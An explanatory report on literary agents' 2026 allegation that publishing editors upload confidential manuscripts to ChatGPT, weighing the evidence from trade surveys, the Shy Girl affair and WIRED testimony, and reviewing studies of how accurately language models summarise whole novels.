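# Literary agents' complaint that editors put confidential manuscripts into ChatGPT

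## How manuscripts reach editors and why they are confidential

Literary agents sell unpublished books by sending them in confidence to editors who might buy them. In early April 2026 The Bookseller, the trade magazine of British publishing, reported that some editors were putting these manuscripts into ChatGPT to get through them faster. Gordon Wise, an agent at Curtis Brown, told the magazine that this was "not responsible behaviour", according to AI Humanist's *Please understand whatever you feed to AI you publish in AI*, a newsletter post published the day after the report. A few weeks earlier, the publisher Hachette had withdrawn a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, on suspicion that AI had written much of it.

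### From the author to the editor

A first-time novelist normally finishes the whole book before sending it to several agents. According to *Publishers don't know how to deal with AI* (Dorn, 2026), an agent who sees promise takes the author through rounds of edits, and the book then goes "on submission" to editors at publishing houses. Publishers used to do much of the structural editing themselves. Dorn reports that agencies now have to submit nearly publishable work to make a sale, so the manuscript an editor receives is usually close to the finished novel.

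Agents choose which editors receive a manuscript. One agent told Penguin that she picks editors by their tastes and keeps second and third lists in case the first round fails. Agents often send a book to several editors at once. Pan Macmillan's *Tor UK acquires Talia Hibbert's spicy romantasy in heated fifteen-publisher auction* reports that one novel, *The Last Thorn*, drew fifteen bidders around the world. Some publishers also accept manuscripts directly from authors. According to Andrew Lownie Literary Agency's *The Acquisitions Process* (2014), these publishers often employ someone to glance at each submission and decide which ones an editor should see.

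Agents usually send a manuscript with a pitch that gives the author's name (a secret if the book will be published under a pseudonym) and a short biography. The pitch often includes sales figures for the author's earlier books and a few comparison titles, which are published books that show where the new one would fit in the market. The text of a memoir may also reveal private information, such as the author's illness or divorce, and details about relatives who don't know the book exists.

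### Inside the publishing house

Submissions go to a commissioning editor, called an acquiring editor in the US, who reads them and proposes which books the publisher should buy. In *What happens when an editor loves your book?*, a working editor who writes a newsletter as honesteditor describes immediately sending a well-pitched submission to a Kindle and to an assistant, who logs it in a spreadsheet. The editor rarely has time to read submissions during the working week. Documents sent to a Kindle normally go through an Amazon account, so some manuscripts already pass through a technology company's servers even when no one uses a chatbot.

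An editor who likes the book has to persuade colleagues, and usually writes them a short report on what happens in the story, which books it resembles and who might buy it. A chatbot can draft such a report in a minute or so.

The British agency Mushens Entertainment describes two rounds of discussion. Other editors first consider the book at an editorial meeting. If they like it, the editor takes it to an acquisitions meeting, usually the following week so that more people have time to read it. Management, sales, publicity, marketing, rights, international sales and finance may all attend. Penguin's *Understanding publishing jargon* describes acquisitions meetings as weekly, so a busy publisher is circulating several unpublished books among its departments at once.

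At Hodder, a Hachette company, the managing director first has to agree that the book should go further. The sales team then estimates how many copies it could sell in each territory and format, honesteditor explains in *Acquisitions Meetings*, and the editor compares the likely margin with the advance, the money the publisher would pay the author up front. The editor then makes an offer or turns the book down. According to Mushens Entertainment, a common cause of disappointing rejections is that the editor loves a novel but the wider team does not.

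According to the Society of Young Publishers' *The Early Editorial Process*, most purchases happen when an editor eventually reads a manuscript, likes it and makes an offer, rather than through an auction. With or without an auction, a dozen or more people at one publisher may have had the file by the end, and the same may be true at every other publisher on the agent's list. Nothing in the process obliges a publisher that declines a manuscript to find and delete its copies.

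### Confidentiality by custom

Hardly any of these readers has promised the author anything in writing. The author and publisher sign a contract only after an offer succeeds, when all the reading described above is done. Pan Macmillan's announcement for *The Last Thorn* names two buyers, one for each side of the Atlantic. The losing bidders had presumably read the book too, but losing bidders sign no contract. An agent can demand a non-disclosure agreement before sending a manuscript, and might well do so for a celebrity's secrets, but signing one for every novel would slow the trade severely.

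Editors owe duties to their employers, and English law can protect a confidence without a contract. Day to day, though, it is mainly custom that keeps manuscripts confidential. Agents and editors deal with one another for decades, and an editor who shared a manuscript outside the publishing house would soon stop receiving good ones.

A book makes money through separate sales of rights, and the author's potential loss depends on those sales. The Bookseller's *Wildfire wins heated four-way auction for two books by M L Rio* gives a typical example. Wildfire, a Hachette imprint (a brand with its own editors and list), bought British, most Commonwealth and exclusive European rights in two books. Two American publishers each bought the North American rights to one of the books. Rio's first novel had already sold to publishers in 19 foreign territories. Film and television rights are also sold separately,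 and some of these deals come long after the first.

Each sale goes better if the agent controls who has read the book and when. A publisher that makes a "pre-empt", a large early offer meant to shut out rivals, is paying partly to decide before those rivals have read the book. If a draft is already circulating, a film producer or a German publisher may read a rough version and lose interest before the agent has pitched it. An editor who learns that four other publishers have rejected the book may offer less. A thriller that relies on a twist is worth less once the twist has been posted on a fan forum.

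Criminals also target manuscripts. BookBrowse reports that Penguin Random House warned its staff about thieves with "a sophisticated understanding of our business" who were trying to steal them. In Britain the fraudsters posed as agents and foreign-rights staff, writing from addresses that looked genuine, and Pan Macmillan briefed its employees after similar attempts. The head of another large publisher said that scams aimed at contracts were old but attempts to steal manuscripts were new. Somebody therefore finds the files worth stealing, and a system that relies on familiar names is vulnerable to impersonation. It is harder to say how much a leak costs an author. The argument about lost bids is inferred from how auctions work, and no count of damaged deals supports it.

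### Chatbots and company tools

A large language model is an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text how to produce and analyse text. OpenAI's ChatGPT is built on such models. A user can attach a novel to a message, ask for a summary and get one almost immediately.

People use these models mainly through consumer chatbots or enterprise tools. A consumer chatbot is a public service that a person uses through a personal account, under the provider's standard terms. An enterprise tool runs under a contract with the user's company that specifies how files are stored, who can see them and whether the provider may train models on them. The two can look much the same on screen, and OpenAI sells both under the ChatGPT name, so knowing that an editor put a manuscript into ChatGPT isn't enough to tell which terms cover it.

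Using AI at work does not in itself break publishing's rules. *Author Editor Relationships in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a 2025 Bookseller investigation in which 68 percent of industry respondents said their company had a policy on generative AI, and 22 percent felt "very much encouraged" to use it. Neither figure is specific to submissions.

### The *Shy Girl* affair

Mia Ballard self-published *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Its heroine, Gia, who is broke and depressed, agrees to live as a rich man's pet if he pays off her debts. The book reached the top of Amazon's horror chart that spring. By May, according to Dorn, a reader on Reddit was wondering whether it was "entirely AI written".

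Dorn, drawing on early coverage in The Bookseller, reports that Wildfire bought *Shy Girl* without an agent, through a commissioning editor who dealt directly with Ballard. This is still an unusual way into a large publisher, though one agent told Dorn that colleagues now scan Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library, for promising work. Wildfire published the book in the UK on 6 November 2025, according to its NetGalley listing for advance readers. Orbit's *Acquisition Announcement* shows that Orbit, another Hachette imprint, acquired the North American rights from Wildfire. Orbit planned an American edition for April 2026 with extra chapters and a short story.

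Readers kept complaining, first in a long Reddit post and then in a YouTube video of well over two hours. In March 2026 a New York Times reporter took evidence of AI use to Hachette, which cancelled the American edition and stopped selling the British one. Somers (2026), in *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated*, reports that the company insisted Orbit made the decision before the article ran. Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question* says Hachette announced it later on the same day the reporter approached the company. These accounts can both be true if the reporter's questions came before the decision and the article came after it.

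The best-known estimate in the case comes from Max Spero, the founder of Pangram, which sells software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. His test put the AI-generated share of the book at 78 percent, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*. The New York Times also ran several detection tools, and pointed to gaps in logic and a glut of melodramatic adjectives. Even if the estimate is right, it cannot show who put the AI text there. Ballard denies using AI, and told the Times that someone else had used it while editing the book. Publishers Weekly reports that this person was a friend who acted without Ballard's knowledge, and that Ballard is "pursuing legal action".

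Hachette's conclusion is less clear than the headlines suggest. The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves* says the company found that AI generated large portions of the book. Wall (2026), in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, finds no definitive statement from Hachette on the accusation, only that it described its review as thorough and lengthy, and warns that a cancellation prompted by doubt may look like a verdict. In April, the Authors Guild, the American writers' organisation, was still asking what the review had consisted of and whether Ballard had been able to respond to it. Thad McIlroy, an industry consultant quoted in Publishers Weekly, doubts that nobody at Hachette knew about the online suspicions beforehand, since online chatter is the main reason for a publisher to buy a self-published book.

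The *Shy Girl* affair was about how the book was written, not about confidentiality. The book was already on public sale when Wildfire bought it, so no editor could have leaked it. The affair influenced submissions indirectly, through the questions publishers and authors then began to ask each other.

### Questions in both directions

Publishers had a commercial reason to ask. Standard contracts make the author promise that the text is original, which the Authors Guild takes to mean created by a human. Machine-generated text has no copyright under American law, so a publisher that unknowingly buys it may be unable to stop others from copying it. Wall suspects this was a major concern for Hachette. The Guild now tells authors to disclose any AI-generated text, characters or plot to their publisher, because they could lose the whole contract if they include more than a minimal amount without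 saying so.

Penguin Random House, the only one of the five biggest trade publishers to answer Publishers Weekly's questions, said that it had trained editorial staff to talk to authors and illustrators about the limits on AI use. Agents were also asking about AI use, having noticed more AI-written work in their inboxes. It is hard to say where to draw the line, because "it's a gradient", as one agent quoted in Jane Friedman's *Agents and Publishers Confront AI Use in Submissions* put it, obvious at the extreme and gradually subtler below that.

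Authors could see that the people asking also used AI. According to Publishers Weekly, Hachette says in its guidance for authors that it uses AI for "operational" tasks but not "creative" ones, and concedes that the distinction can be hard to define. Summarizing a submission, for example, is office paperwork for a meeting and also somebody's first reading of a novel. Dorn asked more than 30 book editors how they were handling AI-generated submissions and got no answer from any of them. A corporate publishing employee who spoke anonymously said that operational staff were certainly using AI, and that the remaining editors were overworked and sometimes skipped steps. Before The Bookseller's report on editors and ChatGPT came out, Hannah Bowman, who chairs the AI committee of the Association of American Literary Agents, had called for openness about AI tools from "any party" to a book.

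After that report, the Authors Guild asked publishers for much the same openness that they wanted from writers. According to Jane Friedman's *Authors Guild Adds a New AI Clause to Their Model Contract*, it called on publishers to make sure that authors give written permission before anyone uploads their work to an AI system, and that nobody trains a model on authors' work or personal information. A publisher that suspects an author of using AI can point to a promise in a signed contract, but an author whose novel is still on submission has no contract with the publisher.

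Both arguments continued into the autumn. In October 2026 The A.V. Club's *Read This* covered a Wired feature in which bestselling authors, speaking anonymously, accused the biggest publishers of forcing AI tools into the work on their books. They said the results included invented quotations. A month later, in The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, whose agent had reportedly dropped her novel *Wild Horse Country*, offered drafts, research and handwritten notes as proof that she wrote it.

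## What the agents alleged and how strong the evidence is

The accusation against editors rests mainly on a few sentences that Gordon Wise gave to a reporter. There is fair evidence that some editors have wanted to put submissions into chatbots, and it would be surprising if none had, but there is almost no evidence of how many have. The published accounts don't identify any editor who did it or any manuscript that was put into a chatbot.

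Heloise Wood wrote the story for The Bookseller under the headline "Some editors 'uploading confidential manuscripts to ChatGPT to read quickly', agent claims". Wood, then the magazine's deputy news editor, had discussed an earlier survey of AI in publishing on the careers podcast episode *Talking AI with The Bookseller* (2025). The ChatGPT story apparently appeared on Thursday 2 April 2026. Bruce Barcott, who usually publishes his AI Humanist newsletter on Saturdays, was alarmed enough to send a response the next day.

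### Wise's complaint

Wise objected to editors putting confidential manuscripts into "ChatGPT or other open AI platforms" to help them "read" books quickly, because of "the security risks involved in handing over such property to a third party". The agent entrusted the manuscript to an editor, but a company the agent has never dealt with now holds a copy. This objection applies however good the summary is, and even if the company never trains a model on the text.

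Taken literally, the objection would also apply when editors send manuscripts to their Kindles through Amazon, another third party. Editors already do this, and agents seem to accept it. Presumably the difference is that an AI company might have its own use for a good unpublished novel. Wise doesn't address this in the quoted remarks.

The quotation marks around "read" suggest a further grievance, that editors aren't reading the manuscripts themselves. Authors put up with long delays because they believe somebody is reading their work carefully. After the *Shy Girl* affair, one hopeful author, quoted by Dorn, complained of constantly hearing that publishing is rigorous and discerning and "that's why we have to wait months to hear back". The wait would be harder to justify if an editor relied on a chatbot's summary, even if the manuscript never leaked.

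According to *Author Editor Relationships in the Age of AI*, Wise said that publishers, agents and authors should all want to protect human creativity, and should also accept that AI is useful "if used responsibly". A publisher could therefore partly address his complaint by giving editors an AI tool that keeps manuscripts under the company's control. He might still object to an editor rejecting a novel based on an AI summary.

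Most alarmingly, Wise said in his statement that conversations around the March 2026 London Book Fair, where agents and publishers meet each year to buy and sell rights, "have indicated that this seems to have become a widely adopted practice". He gave no figures, and he hedged the claim with "indicated" and "seems".

Some people who repeated the story misread the phrase "open AI platforms". Wise evidently meant platforms open to the public, since he named ChatGPT and then referred to "other" ones. In *Author Editor Relationships in the Age of AI*, Tom Rae describes editors uploading manuscripts to "OpenAI software", which changes the accusation. Wise's phrase covers Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude when an editor uses them through a personal account, but it probably excludes the enterprise version of ChatGPT. Rae's wording does the reverse.

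Other retellings differed on how common the practice was. The Bookseller's headline used "some editors", and Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing business, kept to "some editors and publishing professionals". But Barcott wrote that editors "are now routinely feeding entire manuscripts" into chatbots, and warned that uploading a book amounts to publishing it. The word "routinely" was his own, as readers could see from Wise's words, which he printed underneath.

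Barcott also wrote that the editors wanted plot summaries and market comparisons. Wise mentions neither in the quoted remarks, so this detail probably comes from elsewhere in Wood's story. It is plausible, because editors include both in the reports they write for colleagues. An editor might also want a summary earlier, to decide whether to read the manuscript at all. The agent would probably mind that more, because the chatbot would then influence which manuscripts a person reads.

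### What the agents could have known

Nothing in Wise's quoted remarks suggests that he had seen an editor upload a book. An agent could hardly see this happen, because the editor does it alone, and the email the agent later receives may look the same whether or not the editor used ChatGPT.

Wise's evidence was hearsay, and his quoted remarks don't make clear whether it came from editors or other agents. If editors told him they had put manuscripts into ChatGPT themselves, that would be strong evidence about those editors. Suspicions from other agents would be much weaker evidence, because five agents repeating a suspicion at the same fair may all have heard it from one person.

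He is still worth taking seriously, because he made the claim under his own name even though he makes his living selling books to the people he accused. Agents gain something if publishers accept tighter terms on AI, but that seems a weak motive for offending his customers in their own trade magazine.

Barcott and Rae both quote the story, but neither names an editor or a publishing house, or includes a reply from a publisher. Wise may have had good reason to leave out names, since naming an editor could expose whoever had talked to him. But an accusation without names is hard to investigate or rebut. Any publisher could assume that Wise meant somebody else, whereas Hachette had to respond over *Shy Girl* because a reporter had evidence about that particular book.

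Jane Friedman's *Editors and publishers using AI for manuscript summaries* also relies on "conversations at London Book Fair" for the claim that some editors were using AI to summarize manuscripts. Her article adds to the evidence only if she had these conversations herself, rather than passing on what Wise told The Bookseller. In that case, two people would have heard the same thing at the same event, making it less likely that Wise had misunderstood.

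The story also quoted Clare Alexander, of the agency Aitken Alexander, who said that agencies' rights teams were trying to settle on wording to protect authors' text and to find out how much different publishers were using AI. She admitted that this had been "difficult".

Alexander presumably knew about these efforts first-hand, but she describes agents trying to find out what publishers do, which is slightly at odds with calling the practice "widely adopted". If most editors uploaded manuscripts openly, a well-connected agency would not need to ask. The practice could still be common if editors, who would have good reason to keep quiet about it, did so.

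Readers of The Bookseller disagreed in the comments. One, who identified as an unpublished author, called the story "so depressing to read" and hated the thought that a trusted person might upload a manuscript "to OpenAI where it could be exploited". Another found it "inconceivable" that nobody in publishing would use AI this way to cut their workload, and thought the practice inevitable, though not necessarily legitimate. As Rae quotes them, neither commenter describes a case they had seen.

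The argument that this was bound to happen is stronger than it looks, though. Many people handle submissions for a living, most of them have too many, and ChatGPT is quick, so some of them have surely tried it. But that doesn't establish whether one editor in fifty does it or one in two.

At least one agent had considered the possibility years before. When Google's chatbot was still called Bard, Sam Edenborough, rights director at the agency Greyhound Literary, asked in The Bookseller whether editors and scouts would "begin to rely on AI reports on manuscripts under consideration". Edenborough leaned towards no, arguing that language models are incapable of genuine invention, but granted that they might be useful for summarizing text. The prediction looks shaky now, because an editor with forty submissions to get through wants summaries, which don't require invention.

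Edenborough also mentioned a rumour that a global publishing group was using translation software on books it had acquired. The rumour prompted the agency to change its standard translation contract to require a qualified human translator. Acting on it made sense because the new wording was easy to add and the agency would have looked foolish if it had waited for proof. Agents can reasonably treat Wise's warning the same way and ask every publisher for a promise about chatbots without knowing how many editors use them.

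### Surveys of AI in the book trade

Rae's article reports the complaint alongside The Bookseller's 2025 survey of AI at work, in which 22 percent of respondents said they were "very much encouraged" to use AI and 68 percent said their company had a policy on it. Rae doesn't say how many people answered. Wood also wrote about the survey, under a headline with "incredibly useful" and "hallucinatory and racist" as contrasting descriptions of the tools.

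Neither figure measures how often editors upload manuscripts. A company can encourage its marketing department to use AI and still forbid its editors to put manuscripts into it. A policy may permit the practice, ban it or not mention it. The Bookseller's *Publishers outline AI practices in attempt to balance efficiency and creativity* reports that a number of Britain's biggest publishing groups have issued guidance to staff, but guidance is evidence of what employers want rather than of what editors do, which was Wise's complaint. While 68 percent of respondents reported having a policy, almost a third did not, and an editor at a company without one would have had to decide alone whether uploading a manuscript was acceptable.

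In the United States, 63 percent of the 726 respondents to Publishers Weekly's 2025 salary and jobs survey said their companies were using AI "in some way". The share has risen steadily since the magazine first asked, according to its *Salary and Jobs Report 2025* (2025). Publishers Weekly's *The Five and Unders* (2024) put the share at 53 percent, up from 23 percent in 2022, and found that only a quarter of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on their jobs.

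The 63 percent is a share of employees, not companies. Penguin Random House introduced an internal ChatGPT tool in April 2024 so that staff could "safely experiment with generative AI during their daily work". Anyone there who filled in the survey could truthfully answer yes, even if they had never opened the tool, so a few very large publishers could raise the total considerably.

Rachel Noorda, who researches publishing at Portland State University, told Publishers Weekly that she believes publishers use AI more than they admit, and cited the Penguin Random House tool. That is a poor example of concealment, since the company issued a statement about the tool. But the tool does bear on Wise's complaint, because a Penguin Random House editor who mentions at a book fair that a novel went through ChatGPT may mean the company's own version. A listener could easily think the editor had uploaded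 it to a personal account, and people retelling the story would repeat the mistake unless somebody had asked.

The Book Industry Study Group, an American trade body, and BookNet Canada asked people in the book industry about their own use of AI and their organization's. They received 559 responses in 2025, according to BookNet Canada's *Results from the AI use across the North American book industry survey*. Some 46 percent of respondents used AI themselves, and 48 percent said their organization did. Among individuals, the most common use was administrative or operational work, at 24 percent, followed by marketing and data analysis, at 20 percent each. An editor who had a chatbot summarize a submission for a meeting might well have called that administrative work, so the results could include cases of the practice without identifying them.

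Many of the respondents had nothing to do with submissions. Publishers Weekly's *Book industry is divided over AI adoption, says BISG survey* lists libraries, manufacturers, consultants, retailers and service providers alongside publishers. Their most common worry, shared by 86 percent, was weak control over the use of copyrighted material. People in the trade evidently know about the risk to authors' work, but they may not all act on that knowledge.

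The closest thing to evidence against Wise is the 2026 edition of the survey, which drew 771 responses from the United States and Canada, according to Literatur & Technologie's *KI im Buchmarkt 2026*, a German blog post. The share of organizations using AI rose from 48 to 63 percent (the match with the Publishers Weekly figure is a coincidence), but the share of individuals using it fell from 46 to 38 percent. If "widely adopted" means that most editors upload manuscripts, the claim can be true only if editors use AI far more than the book trade as a whole, where most respondents said they didn't use it.

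That is possible. AI use varies widely across the trade, from 61 percent among publishers to 11 percent among independent bookshops. Big companies receive most agented submissions, and 88 percent of organizations with more than 100 employees use AI. Personal use may also have fallen less than the figures suggest, because the two editions had different numbers of respondents and perhaps a different mix. The organizers planned to run the second edition in the summer of 2026, after *Shy Girl* and Wise's remarks, when admitting to AI use had become more embarrassing.

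Other results suggest that the enthusiasm comes from management, which drives the adoption of AI in 61 percent of cases in organizations with more than 100 employees, while teams drive it in only 10 percent. Many employees reported an underlying pressure to use the tools, without training or workable applications. An editor in that position could easily end up experimenting with the work at hand, which is often a manuscript, but an editor who resents the pressure might just as easily refuse to use the tools.

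Measuring what Wise described would take an anonymous survey asking commissioning editors how many of their last twenty submissions they had put into a chatbot. It would also need to ask whose account they used and whether they had read the book, because an editor who gets a summary from a company tool after finishing a novel has done something quite different from one who pastes it into a free account and never reads it. None of the figures above distinguishes between these editors. Researchers have studied authors' attitudes to AI much more than the habits of the people who choose books.

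### Testimony from inside the publishers

The most useful evidence since Wise's remarks came in October 2026, when the American technology magazine WIRED published interviews with more than two dozen publishing workers, who spoke anonymously to protect their jobs. According to Bot Mutiny's *HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster and Hachette Staff Say Publishers Quietly Use AI* (2026), the workers said their companies were using large language models to email literary agents, write publicity and back-cover copy, design covers and make marketing material, often because executives wanted it. IBTimes UK's *Publishers Accused of Using AI Behind the Scenes* (2026) also emphasizes marketing, communications and pressure to adopt the tools. The workers could see what agents can only guess at, but most of what they described happens after a publisher has bought the book.

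One source told WIRED that several HarperCollins editors had asked for permission to put entire manuscripts into an "open-loop" AI tool, and that the company's legal team had refused. "Open-loop" seems to mean roughly what Wise meant by "open", a tool that takes the text outside the company's control. HarperCollins did not respond to WIRED's requests for comment.

If the source is right, several editors at one of the largest publishers wanted to do something very like what Wise described, and thought the lawyers might agree. This supports Wise's claim that editors are tempted, but it doesn't show that any of them went ahead. They may have dropped the idea when the lawyers refused. Editors who ask the legal department first are also probably the careful ones, since anyone who intended to upload a book regardless had no reason to draw attention to it. It is also unclear from the account whether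 the manuscripts were submissions or books already under contract.

HarperCollins had meanwhile been pushing its staff to use AI. It had bought licences for Claude, ChatGPT and Jasper, a marketing platform. One employee said that the leaders who bought the Claude licences "very quickly realized they didn't know how to implement them". The company then "voluntold" dozens of junior and senior staff to become "AI Champions", who had to think of uses for the tools in monthly brainstorming sessions. An editor could easily have left one of these sessions with the idea of summarizing submissions. The refusal the source described was about open-loop tools, so it is unclear what the lawyers would have told an editor who asked about a licensed one.

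Agents also told WIRED that earlier in 2026 they began to suspect particular editors at the biggest publishers of using AI to write rejection letters. Employees at all three companies said they believed the agents were right, though such a belief is weaker evidence than having seen a colleague do it. Simon & Schuster staff also described a workshop with OpenAI representatives where one recommended use of ChatGPT was writing emails to literary agents. Hachette told WIRED that it does not support using AI to communicate with authors and partners.

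An editor can use AI to write a rejection without uploading the manuscript. An editor who has read the book can type that the voice is charming but the middle sags, and ask for a kind letter saying so. Another may paste in the whole novel and ask for reasons to decline it. In both cases the agent gets a fluent, courteous paragraph with a detail or two about the book. The suspicion that rejections are AI-written is therefore not direct evidence that editors upload manuscripts. It does make Wise's claim somewhat more believable, because an editor who lets a chatbot write to agents may also be willing to let it read their submissions.

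Some staff told WIRED they were experimenting with AI reluctantly because layoffs had left them with more work. One said large teams had shrunk to five or six people who were doing "double or triple the number of books". Dorn's anonymous source in corporate publishing said that the layoffs had mostly hit managing editors and copy editors, and that there was talk of giving AI the administrative tasks that junior assistants used to do. Assistants traditionally write reports on submissions, and editors still need those reports when they have no assistant.

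Overwork might lead an editor to upload a manuscript, but it could also lead them to stop reading after thirty pages or leave the book unread for three months. Editors did both long before chatbots existed.

Six months after Wise spoke, agents still described the danger as something that might happen. They told WIRED they feared that publishers could paste text from manuscripts into AI tools, and one said that "we've added AI clauses to our contracts" to prevent it. Even Emma Dries, an agent at Triangle House Literary who had worked in editorial at both HarperCollins and Penguin Random House, said, "We need publishers to be clear about what is being used and when."

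At the end of October, another WIRED feature, in which bestselling authors complained about the use of AI in work on their books, also covered Macmillan. According to The A.V. Club's account of the feature, Macmillan staff recalled a welcome party in 2024 for a chatbot called NOA, which the company encouraged them to use for emails, market research and brainstorming. Macmillan later phased out NOA and began trying to introduce Google's Gemini. Kelly Collins, a vice president at Macmillan, told WIRED that the leadership had issued no directives to use Gemini for any part of publishing, "including to evaluate submission letters from agents".

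That is a surprisingly specific thing to deny. Perhaps WIRED asked about it because somebody at Macmillan had raised it. The denial covers only instructions from the leadership, and an editor can use Gemini on a submission without being told to. It also mentions only the letters, which are usually less sensitive than the manuscripts.

The authors' complaints in the same feature are weaker evidence than they seem. One author found quotations in the marketing copy that did not appear in the novel. This suggests that somebody used a chatbot carelessly, but a chatbot can invent quotations whether or not anyone has given it the text. The publisher had also already bought the book.

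Editors have said almost nothing in public. At least 30 turned Dorn down, but Dorn had asked them about submissions written by AI, not about their own use of chatbots. Dorn thought they were afraid of attracting more blame after weeks of abuse on social media. That fear would apply equally to editors who had never used ChatGPT, so their refusals are weak evidence that they used it.

The clearest case of a publisher putting a submission through AI software involved an AI detector. Friedman (2026) writes in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* that a British publisher, reportedly Penguin Random House's Cornerstone, ran a manuscript through Pangram and raised suspicions about AI use, after which the agent dropped the author. The case became public because the publisher acted on the result, but an editor who asks a chatbot for a plot summary has no reason to tell the agent.

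## What ChatGPT can and cannot tell an editor about a book

ChatGPT can give an editor a usable summary of a novel's plot, probably with a few mistakes. Its opinion of the novel's quality is much less useful, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether it can pick the novels a publisher should buy.

Wise complained that editors were using ChatGPT to "read" manuscripts, which the Substack essayist zonamotel, in *On Hachette's Internal Use of AI*, retold as using it to "assess" them. "Read" could mean several things. One editor might want only a plot summary or some comparison titles for a meeting. Another might want a full reader's report on the book's strengths and faults, or even advice on whether to buy it. An editor who reads the book will probably notice a wrong detail in the summary, but one who gets wrong advice may never read the book, and the agent won't find out why.

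### The time an editor could save

At 250 words a minute, a 100,000-word novel takes 6 hours 40 minutes to read. Ten of them take about 67 hours, or more than a month at two hours an evening.

Few editors would read all ten to the end, though. Thirty manuscript pages come to about 9,000 words, or 36 minutes of reading. An editor who stops there on eight of the novels and finishes the other two spends about 18 hours on the batch. If the editor instead had ChatGPT screen all ten and read only the two most promising, that would save 36 minutes on each of the other eight, or less than five hours in total. In that time the editor would have learned how eight authors write, which a plot summary can't convey.

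A chatbot saves an editor a lot of time only when the editor skips books he or she would otherwise have finished. Those are the strong candidates, where a wrong decision does the most harm. A chatbot can also save time on writing the report for colleagues, but the editor can still read the book first.

### How a chatbot processes a whole novel

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English word averages roughly 1.3 tokens, so a 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens. Each model has a context window, which is the most text it can take in at once. The window has to hold the user's instructions and the earlier conversation as well as the manuscript.

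*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists the context windows of several OpenAI models. GPT-4o, the main ChatGPT model of 2024, could take 128,000 tokens, so the novel would have been slightly too long. The o1 model could take 200,000, and GPT-4.1, released in 2025, could take a million, or about seven such novels. These limits apply to software developers who pay to use the models directly. The limits in ChatGPT can be lower, depending on the model and the subscription, and OpenAI changes them from time to time. Two editors who attach the same file and ask the same question may therefore get answers based on different amounts of the book, and the answers may not show this.

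If a novel is too long for the model to process at once, the software can split it into pieces, summarize each one and combine the summaries. This may lose a detail that seemed trivial in chapter 3 but turns out to matter in chapter 30. The software can also search the file for the passages that best match the user's question and give the model only those. Search works well enough for finding the name of the heroine's sister, but badly for judging whether the middle of the book drags, because no passage resembles that question.

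Du and colleagues compared searching with supplying the whole book. They wrote 1,124 questions about 103 novels in English and Chinese, using plot summaries from Wikipedia and Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia, and threw out the questions that any of four leading models could answer without the book. Removing those questions makes the test more relevant to submissions, since a model can't have memorized an unpublished novel.

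In the simplest search, the software divided each book into pieces of 512 tokens and gave the model the three closest matches. For a 130,000-token novel, that is just over 1 percent of the text. Every model scored between 43.5 and 52.3 percent, which suggests that the choice of extracts limited the scores more than the models' ability did. The best score rose to 64.8 percent when the models could search up to eight times. Even eight searches would give a model less than a tenth of that novel. Models that tended to answer confidently when they were wrong did worse at repeated searching, apparently because they stopped too early.

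The strongest models did better when given the whole book. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79.6 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 72.1 percent. But a context window large enough for a novel does not guarantee accurate answers about it. GPT-4.1 mini, a cheaper model with the same million-token window, answered only 49.6 percent correctly, slightly worse than when it searched repeatedly.

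Even the best model got a fifth of the questions wrong, though that probably overstates the problem for a typical submission. The English novels averaged more than 250,000 tokens, about twice the length of the example here, and most models did worse on longer books. The researchers also checked a sample of 100 questions and found that five were not fully correct. They gave no score for human readers, who would also forget things over a book of that length.

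*Narrative World Model* (2026), which proposes a memory system for long serial fiction, reports a less encouraging result for whole-book reading. The model did not do significantly better, statistically, with every earlier chapter than with a selection retrieved by software, although the full chapters contained about seven times as much text. It did much better when it received only the chapters that contained the answer, so it could use the evidence but often failed to find it among the other chapters. It had the most trouble with questions about a story's dramatic shape over a long stretch, which are close to what an editor wants to know.

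These systems have improved quickly. *One Thousand and One Pairs*, a 2024 study cited in *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026), tested whether models could verify claims about novels. They succeeded only 41.6 percent of the time when the claim required reasoning across the whole book. By late 2026 ChatGPT ran on newer models than any OpenAI model in these studies. The newer models would presumably score higher, so the older figures are not a reliable description of what an editor gets today.

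### Mistakes in summaries

An editor who hasn't read the book can't easily spot a mistake in its summary. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) sorts the possible errors in novel summaries into several kinds, including invented facts, wrong names or numbers, and wrong relationships between people or things. A summary that says the wife hid the letter, when it was the sister, will still read well, and the editor may repeat the mistake to colleagues at an acquisitions meeting.

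*LongNovel* (2026), by researchers in China, tested whether models could tell accurate summaries from inaccurate ones. The 600 summaries covered stretches of Chinese novels and chapters from English books, and half of the summaries contained errors. The longest texts averaged about 140,000 tokens by OpenAI's way of counting, close to the length of a 100,000-word novel. At that length, GPT-5.2 was right 74 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 67 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 83 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Only 100 summaries covered texts of that length, so the margin of error is wide, from 65 to 82 percent for GPT-5.2.

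These figures measure how well models catch errors, many of which the researchers had planted. They don't show how often a model makes errors in its own summary of a novel. They matter to an editor who asks ChatGPT to check a summary against the manuscript. Suppose one summary in five contains a serious mistake, and the model is right 74 percent of the time about good and bad summaries alike. Out of 100 summaries, it would catch about 15 of the 20 bad ones and wrongly flag about 21 of the 80 good ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false.

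Models sometimes flagged an error but gave a correction identical to the original sentence, or identified an error partway through their reasoning and then reported that there was none. They also flagged accurate summaries because the wording had changed or a minor detail was missing.

Omissions are harder to measure than inventions, because a thousand-word summary of a 100,000-word novel has to leave out almost everything, and somebody has to decide what matters. An editor might want to know that a minor character's story simply stops in chapter 12, or that very little happens for eighty pages, but a chatbot asked for the plot may mention neither. The summary of a badly paced novel can look just like the summary of a well-paced one, since it lists the events without showing how many pages separate them.

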